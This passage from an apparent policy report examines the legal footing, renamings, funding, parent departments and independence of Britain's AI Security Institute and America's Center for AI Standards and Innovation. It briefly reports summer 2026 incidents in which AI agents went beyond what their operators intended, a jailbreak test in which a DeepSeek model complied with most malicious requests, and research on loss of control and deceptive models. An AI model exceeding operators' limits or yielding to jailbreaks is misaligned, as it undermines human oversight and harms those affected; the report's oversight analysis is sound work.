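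The second report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, came out on 18 November 2026. It gives more attention to the institute, whose work it calls "invaluable". For the institute itself, it asks the government to protect and strengthen companies' voluntary cooperation and the institute's access to talented staff. It also says that the institute "is not a regulator".

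The committee lists ten gaps in Britain's framework, including the state's lack of statutory powers to examine models, require incident reports and stop a model's deployment. It says ministers, who are accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks are acceptable. It recommends combining targeted legislation, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. Its summary does not name a body to hold the new powers, whereas the human rights committee clearly wants a new regulator.

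Parliament could enact everything in the human rights committee's announcement and still leave the institute as easy to close as it is today. An act would establish the new regulator, but the institute would remain a unit that ministers could merge into the regulator or close as a duplicate. ControlAI instead proposes making the institute the regulator. That would give the institute its own act, but it would also give a research body that relies on voluntary access to companies the power to punish them.

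The government replied to the human rights committee on 20 November, six days after the two-month deadline. The reply stressed the continuing role of existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Ten days later Burnham told the Liaison Committee of Commons committee chairs that agreement on international principles should come before further national legislation. He wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, gives the institute a large part in this, including drafting proposals for international standards, but mentions no AI bill.

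G20 leaders are due to meet in November 2027. If ministers waited for the compact before drafting a law, they would have less than two years to pass it before the next general election, due by August 2029. Burnham accepted that AI might develop fast enough to require safeguards sooner. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill now before Parliament would let ministers add some requirements, but he acknowledged that it does not fully address AI. Even a quick international agreement would probably cover companies' duties and leave the institute's place in British law to be decided separately.

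### What the European and South Korean laws guarantee

The European Commission, the European Union's executive, created the EU's AI Office by its own decision in January 2024, before the EU AI Act became law later that year. The act refers to the Office throughout, which makes the Office look much more secure than either institute, but it defines the Office as a function of the Commission and treats each reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission.

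The law therefore protects the Commission's supervisory duties more than it protects the Office. The Commission must supervise developers of general-purpose AI models, and it can demand documents, evaluate models and fine companies. It could reorganize the Office or give its staff to another directorate, but it would still have to carry out those duties. To end them, the European Parliament and the member states' governments would have to amend the act, and only the Commission can propose the amendment. The act does not guarantee the Office a set number of staff or a budget of its own.

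South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024, inside a state-funded electronics research institute. A month later the legislature passed the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. Article 12 of the act, as passed, names the institute and lists its work, including analyzing risks, developing evaluation methods and cooperating with other countries. It allows the science minister to operate such an institute and the government to fund it within the limits of the budget, but it requires neither.

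A future South Korean minister could stop operating the institute without breaking the law. A minister who wanted to reopen it would already have the legal authority under the act. The act also makes the institute more visible than a unit that exists only on a department's organization chart. But one minister still decides whether to have an institute, as in Britain, and the European law is considerably stronger on this point.

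### Why a law can protect the name and not the budget

None of these laws guarantees its institute a sum of money. Obernolte's bill comes closest because it contains figures, but they only authorize funding. If the bill passed and Congress appropriated nothing, the center would still exist in law with a list of duties, but NIST would have to pay for them from other funds or leave them undone. Congress closed the US Office of Technology Assessment in a similar way in 1995, when it stopped funding the office but left the act that had created it in force.

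Congress often appropriates less than it has authorized. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation in fiscal 2024, and Congress gave it about $9.1 billion, less than 60% of that. Congress also spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on programs whose authorizations have expired.

Obernolte's bill could even limit the center's funding, because it authorizes less than President Trump requested for 2027. House rules let members object to an appropriation above the authorized level. The House often waives those rules, but opponents of the increase would have an argument they lack now, because no law currently sets a funding level for the center.

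The campaign group ControlAI wants Congress to go further than Obernolte and make the American body a permanent, independent regulator outside the Commerce Department. The commerce secretary could then no longer close or rename it, or spend its money on other parts of NIST. It would still need an appropriation every year, and would have to seek it without a large department's support.

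## How the institutes' missions have been changed

No law fixes what the British or US institute must do, so the officials in charge can change its mission without a vote. Britain's technology secretary did so in a speech in February 2025, and the US commerce secretary did so in a press statement that June. Neither announced a change to the institute's budget. Budget size is therefore an incomplete measure of a government's support, because the same money may pay for different work the next year.

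### Four kinds of change

Officials have changed the institutes' names, the range of subjects they study, the purpose of their work and the number of tasks they have. Each change affects funding differently.

Renaming an institute is easy and can affect its funding even if its work stays the same, because politicians judge a body partly by its name. By 2025, "safety" suggested regulation to many people in the Trump administration, so a center without the word in its name was probably easier for them to support.

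When a minister narrows an institute's remit without changing its budget, the money for the removed subject goes to the remaining ones. The government then stops studying the removed subject unless another body takes it up.

An institute's purpose can change while its research topics stay the same. Staff can measure a model's hacking skills to warn the public, or to persuade buyers that a foreign rival's model is unsafe. The purpose affects which models they test first, which results they publish, and what they must achieve to justify their next budget.

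Giving an institute more tasks without more money effectively cuts the funding for its existing work. Suppose an institute divides £60 million equally among six teams, so each gets £10 million. If it adds two teams on the same budget, each gets £7.5 million. The original teams lose 25% of their funding, but no budget table would show the cut.

### From safety to security in Britain

Peter Kyle renamed the British institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government said the new name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle added in his speech, published as *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security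 Conference*, that the change matched what most people would expect of such an institute. He said its staff were scientists and should not be deciding what counts as bias.

The institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its founding list of things to test had included biased output, and in February 2024 it had reported that language models could produce biased results. Freedom of speech had apparently never been one of its research areas, so excluding it probably ended no work. But the exclusion distanced the institute from a complaint, common among American Republicans at the time, that AI safety was a cover for censorship.

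Kyle also gave the institute more work. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home office, the interior ministry, to study crimes committed with AI. Its research would include how to stop abusers from generating images of children. The institute would assess models' scientific abilities with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence. He told it to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not the public could download them. Britain would share the results with allies but not discuss them publicly.

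Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, in a letter that his department was dealing with bias in other ways. He cited its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition for ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems. The government had offered up to £400,000 when it launched the challenge in 2023, less than 1% of the institute's yearly budget. Kyle did not say that any of the institute's money would be moved to work on bias.

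### How critics read the British change

In the press release, Kyle also promised that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Both exaggerated a little, since the institute was dropping one subject and adding another.

The removal of bias from the institute's remit drew the most direct criticism. A critic quoted by UKAuthority, a news site about public-sector technology, was "deeply concerned" about the change and feared that the government would fail to address a range of harms it had promised to tackle through the institute. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* also distinguished safety from security, defining safety as including misinformation and AI's effects on society.

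The AI Now Institute (2025), a research group critical of the AI industry, objected to the defense partnership. It saw the government turning toward military and national security uses of frontier models, which it considers dangerous because the models are vulnerable to attack. But Kyle's letter describes the partnership as a way to assess what models can do. It doesn't mention using them in weapons or intelligence work, so the partnership alone is weak evidence of such a turn.

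The UK institute still tests models before their release, which weakens the claim in GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* that it had retreated from prevention. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* likened the change in mission to the American preference for innovation with little regulation, but noted that crime and security were already part of the institute's remit.

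### What the British institute studied before and after

The institute's later work is a better test of Kyle's promise than the reactions of that week. The table compares the founding paper's list of test areas with Kyle's announcements and the research areas listed on the AI Security Institute's website in mid-2026.

| Subject | On the 2023 list | In 2025 and 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks and weapons | Yes | Yes | None apparent |
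| Breaking a model's safeguards | Yes | Yes | None apparent |
| Loss of human control | Yes | Yes, as alignment, control and autonomy | Continued, with new grants |
| Manipulation | Yes | Yes, as human influence | Continued under another label |
| Biased output | Yes | No | Removed |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not separately | Yes, with a new team | Added |

The website lists only examples, so a subject's absence doesn't prove that work on it has ended. The list omits chemical and biological weapons, as well as the crime team's work, although Kyle had announced both subjects as priorities. There is stronger evidence that work on bias has ended, because the minister himself ruled it out.

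AI safety researchers had most reason to worry that loss of control would be dropped as a subject, since it sounds less like a security issue than hacking or terrorism does, but Kyle kept it. He said in Munich that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic, and he warned in his letter to Onwurah that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from the people who misuse them.

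Judging by its grants, the institute also put more effort into what most researchers would call AI safety after it was renamed. In 2024 it launched an £8.5 million program for research on protecting society from AI's harms, such as deepfakes and failures in essential services. In July 2025, five months after the renaming, it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund, partly financed by outside partners, for research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend.

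Research on society also continued. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues at the institute and several universities tested how well 19 language models could change the political opinions of nearly 77,000 people in Britain. An institute working only on cyberattacks and weapons would have had little reason to run this experiment.

Kyle's promise was mostly accurate. Research on dangerous models continued, research on loss of control probably grew, and work on manipulation continued under a new name. The institute stopped working on bias, and it is unclear whether anyone else in government took over testing frontier models for it. The department's published budget lists the institute as a single line, so outsiders cannot tell how much money moved between subjects.

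### From safety to standards in the United States

The American institute's priorities began to change before its name did. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had sent the institute's outside research partners new terms that no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or fairness, and had asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias".

Officials almost kept the word "safety" in the institute's new name. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported on 29 May that they had drafted a press release giving the institute that name and largely the same responsibilities as before. Five days later, Lutnick announced that it would be called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation instead.

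The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gives his reasons for renaming the institute. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The institute had no power to censor or regulate anyone. He also promised that AI systems would "remain secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece for the Harvard Kennedy School, called this language somewhat contradictory and saw a change of emphasis from safety to secure innovation. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for an advocacy group that favors AI safeguards, treated the change as the same core mission under a new name.

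The center kept its voluntary agreements and its tests for dangerous abilities, but Lutnick narrowed its remit to what he called "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". That list is open-ended, but requiring risks to be demonstrable makes it harder to justify studying dangers that researchers expect from future models. The Commerce Department's 2023 announcement of the institute included emerging risks and standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and neither is among the six tasks in Lutnick's statement.

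He also made the center the government's main contact for the AI industry and directed it to assess foreign competitors and resist foreign regulation of American technology. Work on European rules leaves its specialists less time to test models. The center's six tasks cover hidden malicious behavior only in adversaries' systems, although an American model could also deceive its operators.

The table shows the wordings of the institutes' missions side by side. The latest British wording comes from the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page, and the latest American one comes from NIST.

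| Body | Date | Wording | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | 2023 | "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" | Early warning |
| UK institute | February 2025 | "the most serious risks posed by the technology" | Security and crime |
| UK institute | Late 2026 | "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI" | Advice to governments |
| US center | 2024 | "advance the science of AI safety" | Safety research |
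| US center | June 2025 | "industry’s primary point of contact within the U.S. Government" | Service to industry, national security |
| US center | Late 2026 | "harnessing and securing the potential of commercial SI systems" | The same, with "SI" for "AI" |

All three versions of the British institute's mission are about risk. The American wording moved from safety to the potential of commercial products, and the word "safety" does not appear in any of the center's six current tasks.

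### The tasks in the AI Action Plan

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, a list of recommendations for federal agencies, many of which involved the center. Several would have suited the old safety institute, such as the recommendation that the center work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan*, welcomed this recommendation because it recognized that the most powerful systems might bring new kinds of danger.

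The plan also called for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to lead a research program on interpretability, control and robustness, with the center's help. Interpretability research tries to explain why a model produces a particular output, which the model's developers often can't do. MacKenzie's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, considered this research central to the plan. It is one of the main branches of AI safety research, and the White House was now recommending it on national security grounds.

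Other tasks were further from the center's original work. Cybersecurity Dive reported that, under the plan, the center was to help add AI to the standards and practices of incident response teams, the specialists who deal with cyberattacks. It was also to study whether Chinese models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's views.

The plan gave the center more tasks but no more money, and Congress did not raise the center's funding ceiling for fiscal 2026.

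However, some of the work went to other parts of NIST. The agency's cybersecurity and privacy program issued the bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) and, in November, published a report on a May workshop that the plan had prompted. The workshop had more than 400 participants. The center itself contributed to guidance on AI incidents that the NSA (2026), the electronic intelligence agency, announced in October.

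No public record shows how the center's staff divide their time, so the effect of the new tasks on their other research is unknown. The center may have combined the new tasks with tests it was already running, or it may equally have postponed longer studies of model behavior. NIST's news pages cover the center's finished work, so they can't be used to identify work it never started.

### Testing Chinese models

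Evaluations of Chinese models are the most visible new work. NIST lists assessments of several DeepSeek models in 2025, DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and two later models from Z.ai, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

The center's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek included an ordinary safety test that would have fitted its mission in 2024. When staff used a common method of getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. As part of the center's new mission, staff also counted how often each model repeated misleading claims favored by the Chinese government, and found about four times as many in DeepSeek's answers.

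Both kinds of result served the new purpose of showing that Chinese models were riskier and less capable than American ones. The measurements can still be correct, and weak safeguards are a real danger whatever the motive for exposing them, because many companies use downloadable Chinese models. But a center that publishes mainly on foreign models tells the public little about how safe American ones are.

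The published list probably exaggerates the shift, because much of the center's work on unreleased American models may never become public. The list also includes a joint exercise with the UK institute in 2026. The two bodies, then under their old names, had tested models together before release almost two years earlier.

Research on how to test models has continued too. In January 2025 the institute published a second draft of guidelines on preventing misuse of advanced models. On 24 November 2026 the center asked for comments on a new draft, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is how much more a person, such as someone trying to make a weapon, can do with a model than without it. Measuring uplift was central to AI safety testing before the renaming, so this work is the clearest American example of safety research continuing under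 another label.

### The testing role that went to other agencies

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave the Treasury, the NSA, and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to design a testing process for the most capable models. The agencies had to consult NIST's director, among others, but the order did not mention the center and so guaranteed it no role in the process.

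Under the order, classified tests measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out any compulsory license and provides no new money.

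Lutnick had given the center the lead on unclassified evaluations only, and cybersecurity was the first of the three risks listed as examples. The order put the most sensitive cyber tests in a classified process run by others. So officials could take important work away from the center without changing its stated mission.

The center may still do some of the testing. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that the process could build on the center's existing evaluations, and the White House has since taken closer control of the center's staff. But the administration finalized the framework in August without publishing it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported. It is therefore unclear whether this part of the center's safety testing shrank or only moved to other agencies.

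Who does the testing affects the center's budget as well as its influence. Congress will have less reason to grant the center's requested budget increase if the NSA and CISA run the tests that ministers and companies care about most, but the center will need the money even more if it does that work for the two agencies.

### "Super intelligence"

The latest renaming, which changed the least, came on 29 September 2026, when Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in their correspondence, websites and reports. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a new era under that name. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) quotes the order's explanation that improving capabilities "increasingly represent not merely artificial intelligence". Trump had also complained that "artificial" made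 the technology sound fake.

Researchers usually reserve the term "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts consider the government's use of the term more aspirational than accurate. People new to the center might assume from its new name that it studies only such systems, but its subject has not changed.

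Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)* preserves a March 2026 copy of the center's web page. The current page lists the same six tasks in almost the same words, but NIST has replaced "AI" with "SI".

The order had no immediate effect on funding either. According to The Next Web's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026), SI means whatever American law already defines as AI, and the order exempts existing rules, contracts and grants. Money that Congress provides for AI research can therefore still pay for work that NIST now calls SI research.

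A change in the legal definition of AI would matter more. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress and advise on whether it should replace the one in the statute. If Congress adopted a definition limited to the most advanced systems, NIST might need a different legal basis for its work on ordinary ones.

### The international network

The network that links the institutes also dropped "safety" from its name. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes when the United States hosted its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its two oldest members had already dropped "safety" from their own names.

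The new title describes a technical association and does not mention the dangers that led governments to form it. That may help the American center remain a member. Lutnick had told it to protect American companies from foreign regulation, and belonging to a group devoted to measurement is easier to reconcile with that task than belonging to one devoted to safety.

The network has since published key practices and open questions on measuring and evaluating AI systems. This continues work from the San Francisco meeting, where members compared testing methods and presented a joint test of a Meta model. Too little information is public to tell whether they still cooperate as closely on preventing the harms they measure.

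## Parent departments, directors and political independence

Kyle and Lutnick could change the institutes' missions because each ran the department that housed one. A parent department also controls an institute's budget, staff and publications. In 2026 both institutes also came closer to the head of government. Prime Minister Burnham announced in July that the UK institute would move to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports him. The Trump administration has said little publicly about how it supervises the US center, and most of the evidence comes from unnamed officials.

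### What the parent department controls

Neither institute has its own legal identity, so its parent department signs contracts and employs staff on its behalf.

In Britain, the money passes down a chain of officials, which DSIT (2026) described on 14 July, eight days before the government published its plan to break up the department. The Treasury limits what the department may spend without Treasury approval. The permanent secretary, the department's top official, is personally accountable to Parliament for the money and delegates parts of it to senior managers, who delegate it further down. Separate public bodies, such as the Met Office, have more protection because each usually has a board or chief executive responsible for its budget. DSIT did not list the institute among these bodies, so the institute's directors presumably spend whatever share the department's managers give them.

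Ministers can also merge a separate body into its parent department if no act of Parliament protects it. The UK Space Agency was a separate agency of DSIT until the end of March 2026, when the department absorbed it. Ministers had announced the merger seven months earlier.

The parent department also has a say in what an institute publishes. British civil servants need clearance before they publish anything that draws on official information, and NIST reviews its scientists' papers before release. These checks are usually routine. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute published a test of whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked, released some of its evaluation software, and issued a joint statement with Germany.

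The AI Security Institute says it can't publish all its methods and research objectives because its work is too sensitive. This is reasonable, since a detailed account of how to break a model's safeguards would help attackers. But the secrecy also means outsiders can't tell whether the institute held back a result because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

The institute also does not report directly to Parliament. In his February 2025 letter, Kyle promised to keep both Houses informed about its work. Members therefore depended on the account of the minister who controlled the institute, unless a committee called its staff to give evidence.

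### The break-up of DSIT

On 22 July 2026 the government published its plan for DSIT in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Science and innovation went to the business department, and digital services and online safety to the culture department. Responsibility for AI strategy, the use of AI in public services and the AI Security Institute was to move to the Cabinet Office. A new AI Taskforce, close to the Prime Minister, would direct the government's AI strategy and "unlock the opportunities" for growth and public services.

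The institute would work beside a unit whose main job is to promote AI. DSIT also promoted the AI industry while it housed the institute, so this conflict of interest is not new. But the Prime Minister is now more likely to be the one who settles conflicts between promoting AI and making it safe.

The July plan for the institute described the transfer in the future tense and did not mention funding, and the government has apparently not announced that the transfer is complete. The government was clearer about a similar move three months earlier, when Starmer (2026), then Prime Minister, told Parliament that the management of a national security fund "and associated funding" had "permanently moved" to the Cabinet Office.

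In September the Cabinet Office announced a change in the institute's leadership, which suggests it was the parent department. At the end of November the institute's website still placed it within DSIT, but the page was probably out of date, since DSIT had closed by then.

Parliament approved the institute's 2026–27 budget as part of DSIT's Estimate. When a government moves work between departments during the year, it normally adjusts their budgets in revised Estimates, which Parliament votes on in February or March. So Cabinet Office ministers are probably already directing the institute, although Parliament has yet to approve the transfer of its money.

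The Cabinet Office has a much smaller budget than DSIT had, so the institute will make up a larger share of its parent department's budget. This should help the institute while ministers value its work. If they stop valuing it, closing the institute will save a larger share of the department's budget than it would have at DSIT.

### What the move may cost

Large reorganizations of government departments can cost hundreds of millions of pounds. Dunlop gives this figure in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, drawing on 2019 research by her think tank, the Institute for Government. It includes new IT systems, aligning salaries across departments, and lost productivity while staff adjust. The UK's AI safety institute would account for only a small part of such a total. For a unit of its size, the main burden is likely to be the time its managers spend on the move.

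Dunlop calls the break-up a mistake because DSIT had only just recovered from the disruption of being set up in 2023. She also doubts that moving AI policy to the center of government will give it more influence. The Government Digital Service, which builds online public services, struggled to change how other departments worked when it was part of the Cabinet Office.

Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, warned that the departments taking over DSIT's work might lack the capacity to give it enough attention, according to Civil Service World's *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns* (2026). Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026) reported the next day that her committee wanted the government to confirm its plans for science as soon as possible. On 6 August, Civil Service World's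 *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026) quoted her complaint that the distribution of DSIT's teams "remains unconfirmed".

The Science and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026) lists a letter about the changes from three senior ministers, dated 8 September, almost seven weeks after the announcement.

The timing was poor because AI agents were causing security incidents that summer. On 4 September Onwurah wrote to Narayan, the AI minister, about one involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. She asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough. Her letter, which UK Parliament published, went to him at both of his departments, the Cabinet Office and the business department.

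There is little public sign that the reorganization disrupted the institute's work. Its representatives gave evidence to Parliament in October, and the Chancellor gave the institute more money the same month. Slower testing or the loss of a few specialists would be harder to see from outside.

The institute may not stay in the Cabinet Office either, and could easily have to move again if the next Prime Minister is less interested in AI. The July plan moved several units out of the department to "slim down the centre of government". One was the Investment Security Unit, which screens foreign takeovers for security risks. It had moved to the Cabinet Office from the old business department in 2023, and was going back to that department's successor three years later. Responsibility for government cybersecurity had already moved from the Cabinet Office to DSIT in June 2025.

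### Who oversees and leads the UK institute

The House of Commons changed its committees in September to match the new departments. According to Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026), Onwurah's committee, which used to oversee DSIT, would formally cover only the Government Office for Science, a small advisory body. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says it examines the spending, administration and policy of the business department and its public bodies. Neither description covers a unit of the Cabinet Office, which the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee normally oversees.

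In practice, the business committee has done the most. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes its first hearing, on 13 October. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic testified first, followed by representatives of four AI companies, then the institute and senior officials. This led to the committee's November report. Onwurah's committee also held a hearing on the break-up, and the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026) listed AI policy and the new taskforce among the hearing's likely subjects.

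The institute gets plenty of attention from Parliament, but it is unclear which committee is responsible for checking its budget. Committees choose their own inquiries and could lose interest in AI when the news covers it less. A committee with formal responsibility would still have to look at the institute's spending.

The institute's leadership has changed too. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Jade Leung would give up her full-time jobs as chief technology officer and adviser to the Prime Minister at the end of September because of personal circumstances. She became the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford. The government said it would appoint a new prime ministerial adviser "in due course".

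The directors are Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. De Zoete had advised Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, on AI, so his role under a Labour government suggests that party loyalty has not decided who runs the institute. Leung's departure looks orderly, because the government announced it a week ahead, gave a reason and kept her involved.

In early September Burnham abolished the Cabinet committee on digital policy and technology, which left no committee of ministers specifically responsible for science or technology. On 30 November he announced a new committee for AI, with himself as chair. The institute's work should now reach senior ministers more easily, but the new committee could be abolished as quickly as the old one.

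### How the US center lost its directors

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, left in early February 2025, about two weeks after Trump took office. The US delegation to an AI summit in Paris that month did not include the institute's staff. News organizations reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss hundreds of recently hired employees, which threatened an institute that had existed for only about a year. The center has apparently not published how many people it has lost since.

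Turnover was faster in 2026. The center got a new director in April, who lost the job within days, according to the Associated Press story carried by ABC News, which gives no reason. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, says a Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed Fall had served only three months. The head of NIST has since also been the center's acting director.

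An acting director who also runs NIST has to look after its other laboratories, so he has less time for the center than a full-time director would. A permanent director could also argue for the center without having to weigh its needs against those of the other laboratories.

Reports of White House supervision began in October. According to Reuters, The Information cited a senior Commerce official as saying that, about six months earlier, Lutnick had invited White House science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to help manage the center. A White House official said that three of the center's senior staff would move to the White House, and the report said they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. The official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

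| Event | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New director hired and dismissed within days | April 2026 | Reported by the Associated Press as fact |
| Kratsios and Cairncross invited to help manage the center | About April 2026 | One unnamed Commerce official |
| Chris Fall's resignation | July 2026 | Commerce spokesperson, on the record |
| Head of NIST becomes acting director | After Fall's resignation | Reported by the Associated Press as fact |
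| Questions from Congress about unpublished reports | August 2026 | Reported by the Associated Press as fact |
| Plan to move three officials to the White House | October 2026 | One unnamed White House official |
| Center's officials asked to report informally to a White House office | By November 2026 | Two unnamed former officials |

The invitation to Kratsios and Cairncross would have come at about the same time as the April dismissal, but none of these reports connects the two.

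Some White House supervision is likely, because current and former officials described it separately to two news organizations. The Information's sources described shared management and a planned move, but the former officials told the Associated Press only of an informal request. Both current officials also had an interest in how they told the story. The White House official blamed the Commerce Department, and the Commerce official presented the arrangement as Lutnick's idea.

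The White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the center. It is unclear whether the three officials have moved, or whether Kratsios and Cairncross can overrule the acting director. Trump has since named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to coordinate AI policy across the government.

### The halt in published evaluations

By August, OpenAI, whose models the center tests, had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. That month, members of Congress began asking why the center had suddenly stopped releasing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. The Associated Press reported in November that the center was still not publishing its research.

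The halt did not stop everything permanently. The center asked for comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift on 24 November, and NIST's list of published evaluations includes two Z.ai models released after April's DeepSeek model. But the public cannot use a guide to testing methods to find out how a particular American model performed.

No official explanation is public. The White House or the Commerce Department may have withheld finished reports. The center may have finished fewer reports because it was losing staff and had no permanent director. Or some of its cybersecurity results may have become classified after the June order gave the most sensitive tests to the NSA and other agencies.

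Congress could find out why evaluations went unpublished by asking for a list of those the center completed in 2026, with the date of each and the reason it was not published. A long list of finished, unclassified reports would suggest that someone was suppressing them, while a short list would suggest a lack of staff. If most of the unpublished reports concerned cyberattacks, classification would be the most likely cause.

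### Two views of being close to power

Supporters of the American arrangement argue that it could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Their case is plausible because the center had little influence in its old position, even over the export controls on Anthropic's models. Test results are of limited use unless they reach someone with the power to respond in time, and an official who works in the White House is more likely to be present when decisions are made.

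Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that the hope was to have "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" making policy in the public's interest. Even without an order to change a result, these experts may choose milder words or postpone an awkward test if they can lose their jobs within days.

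Political pressure could also make findings more alarming. Burnham wants other governments to agree to a compact on AI safety, and frightening results help him argue for it. In the United States, an evaluation that makes a Chinese model look dangerous supports the administration's trade policy. Pressure to exaggerate may be harder to notice than pressure to stay quiet, because an institute keeps publishing and its warnings may well be true.

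Both views could be right about the same institute. A president might act quickly on results that suit him and suppress the others. So when a leader quotes an institute, that is evidence of its influence but not much evidence of its independence.

The best evidence of an institute's independence would be that it publishes some findings the head of government would rather not hear, about as quickly as welcome ones, and that its directors keep their jobs afterwards. Its public reports would also match what it tells ministers in private. People who argue that closeness to the head of government brings benefits would have to point to decisions or funding that changed because of the institute's advice.

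### What the British letter shows

On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors wrote to Burnham about the growing risks of AI, and they published the letter the next day (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they wrote that AI systems improving themselves without human involvement had come "a lot closer in recent months". They also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

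The directors' letter is strong evidence of their influence. Burnham quoted it to the Liaison Committee the day after it was dated and used it to support his plan for the G20. He had already called the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend, so the letter may have done more to reinforce his concern than to create it. He also quoted the directors' caution, including their statement that they "remain highly uncertain".

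The letter is much weaker evidence of independence. The Prime Minister's Office says that Burnham asked the institute to publish it that afternoon. The letter's official page, AI Security Institute (2026), went online about ten minutes after his press release. The warning was unwelcome to AI companies, but it suited the Prime Minister. In the passages that Reuters quoted, the directors assessed the technology and its safeguards and did not criticize government policy.

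If the institute's directors published a letter saying that voluntary cooperation from companies was no longer enough, while Burnham was still putting off an AI bill, it would be much better evidence that they can disagree with the government in public. The business committee has already pointed out that such cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release. As civil servants, the directors would be unlikely to publish such a letter without a minister's permission.

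A less prominent case is more encouraging. On 7 September, Narayan (2026, *Artificial intelligence update*) told Parliament about incidents over the summer in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended. The institute had reported one of them, as had OpenAI and Anthropic. This was embarrassing for a body that advises others on controlling AI, but neither the institute nor the minister hid it. However, this is only one case, and disclosure was easier because two leading companies had had similar problems.

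Healey announced the extra £120 million less than three months after the plan to move the institute, which fits the view that closeness brings money. But the announcement also followed the summer's incidents, and the Prime Minister's Office describes a wider £500 million package in the same Budget for tests of frontier AI, cyber defenses, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. A government worried about security might have spent the money even if the institute had stayed in a science department.

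### The same test in the United States

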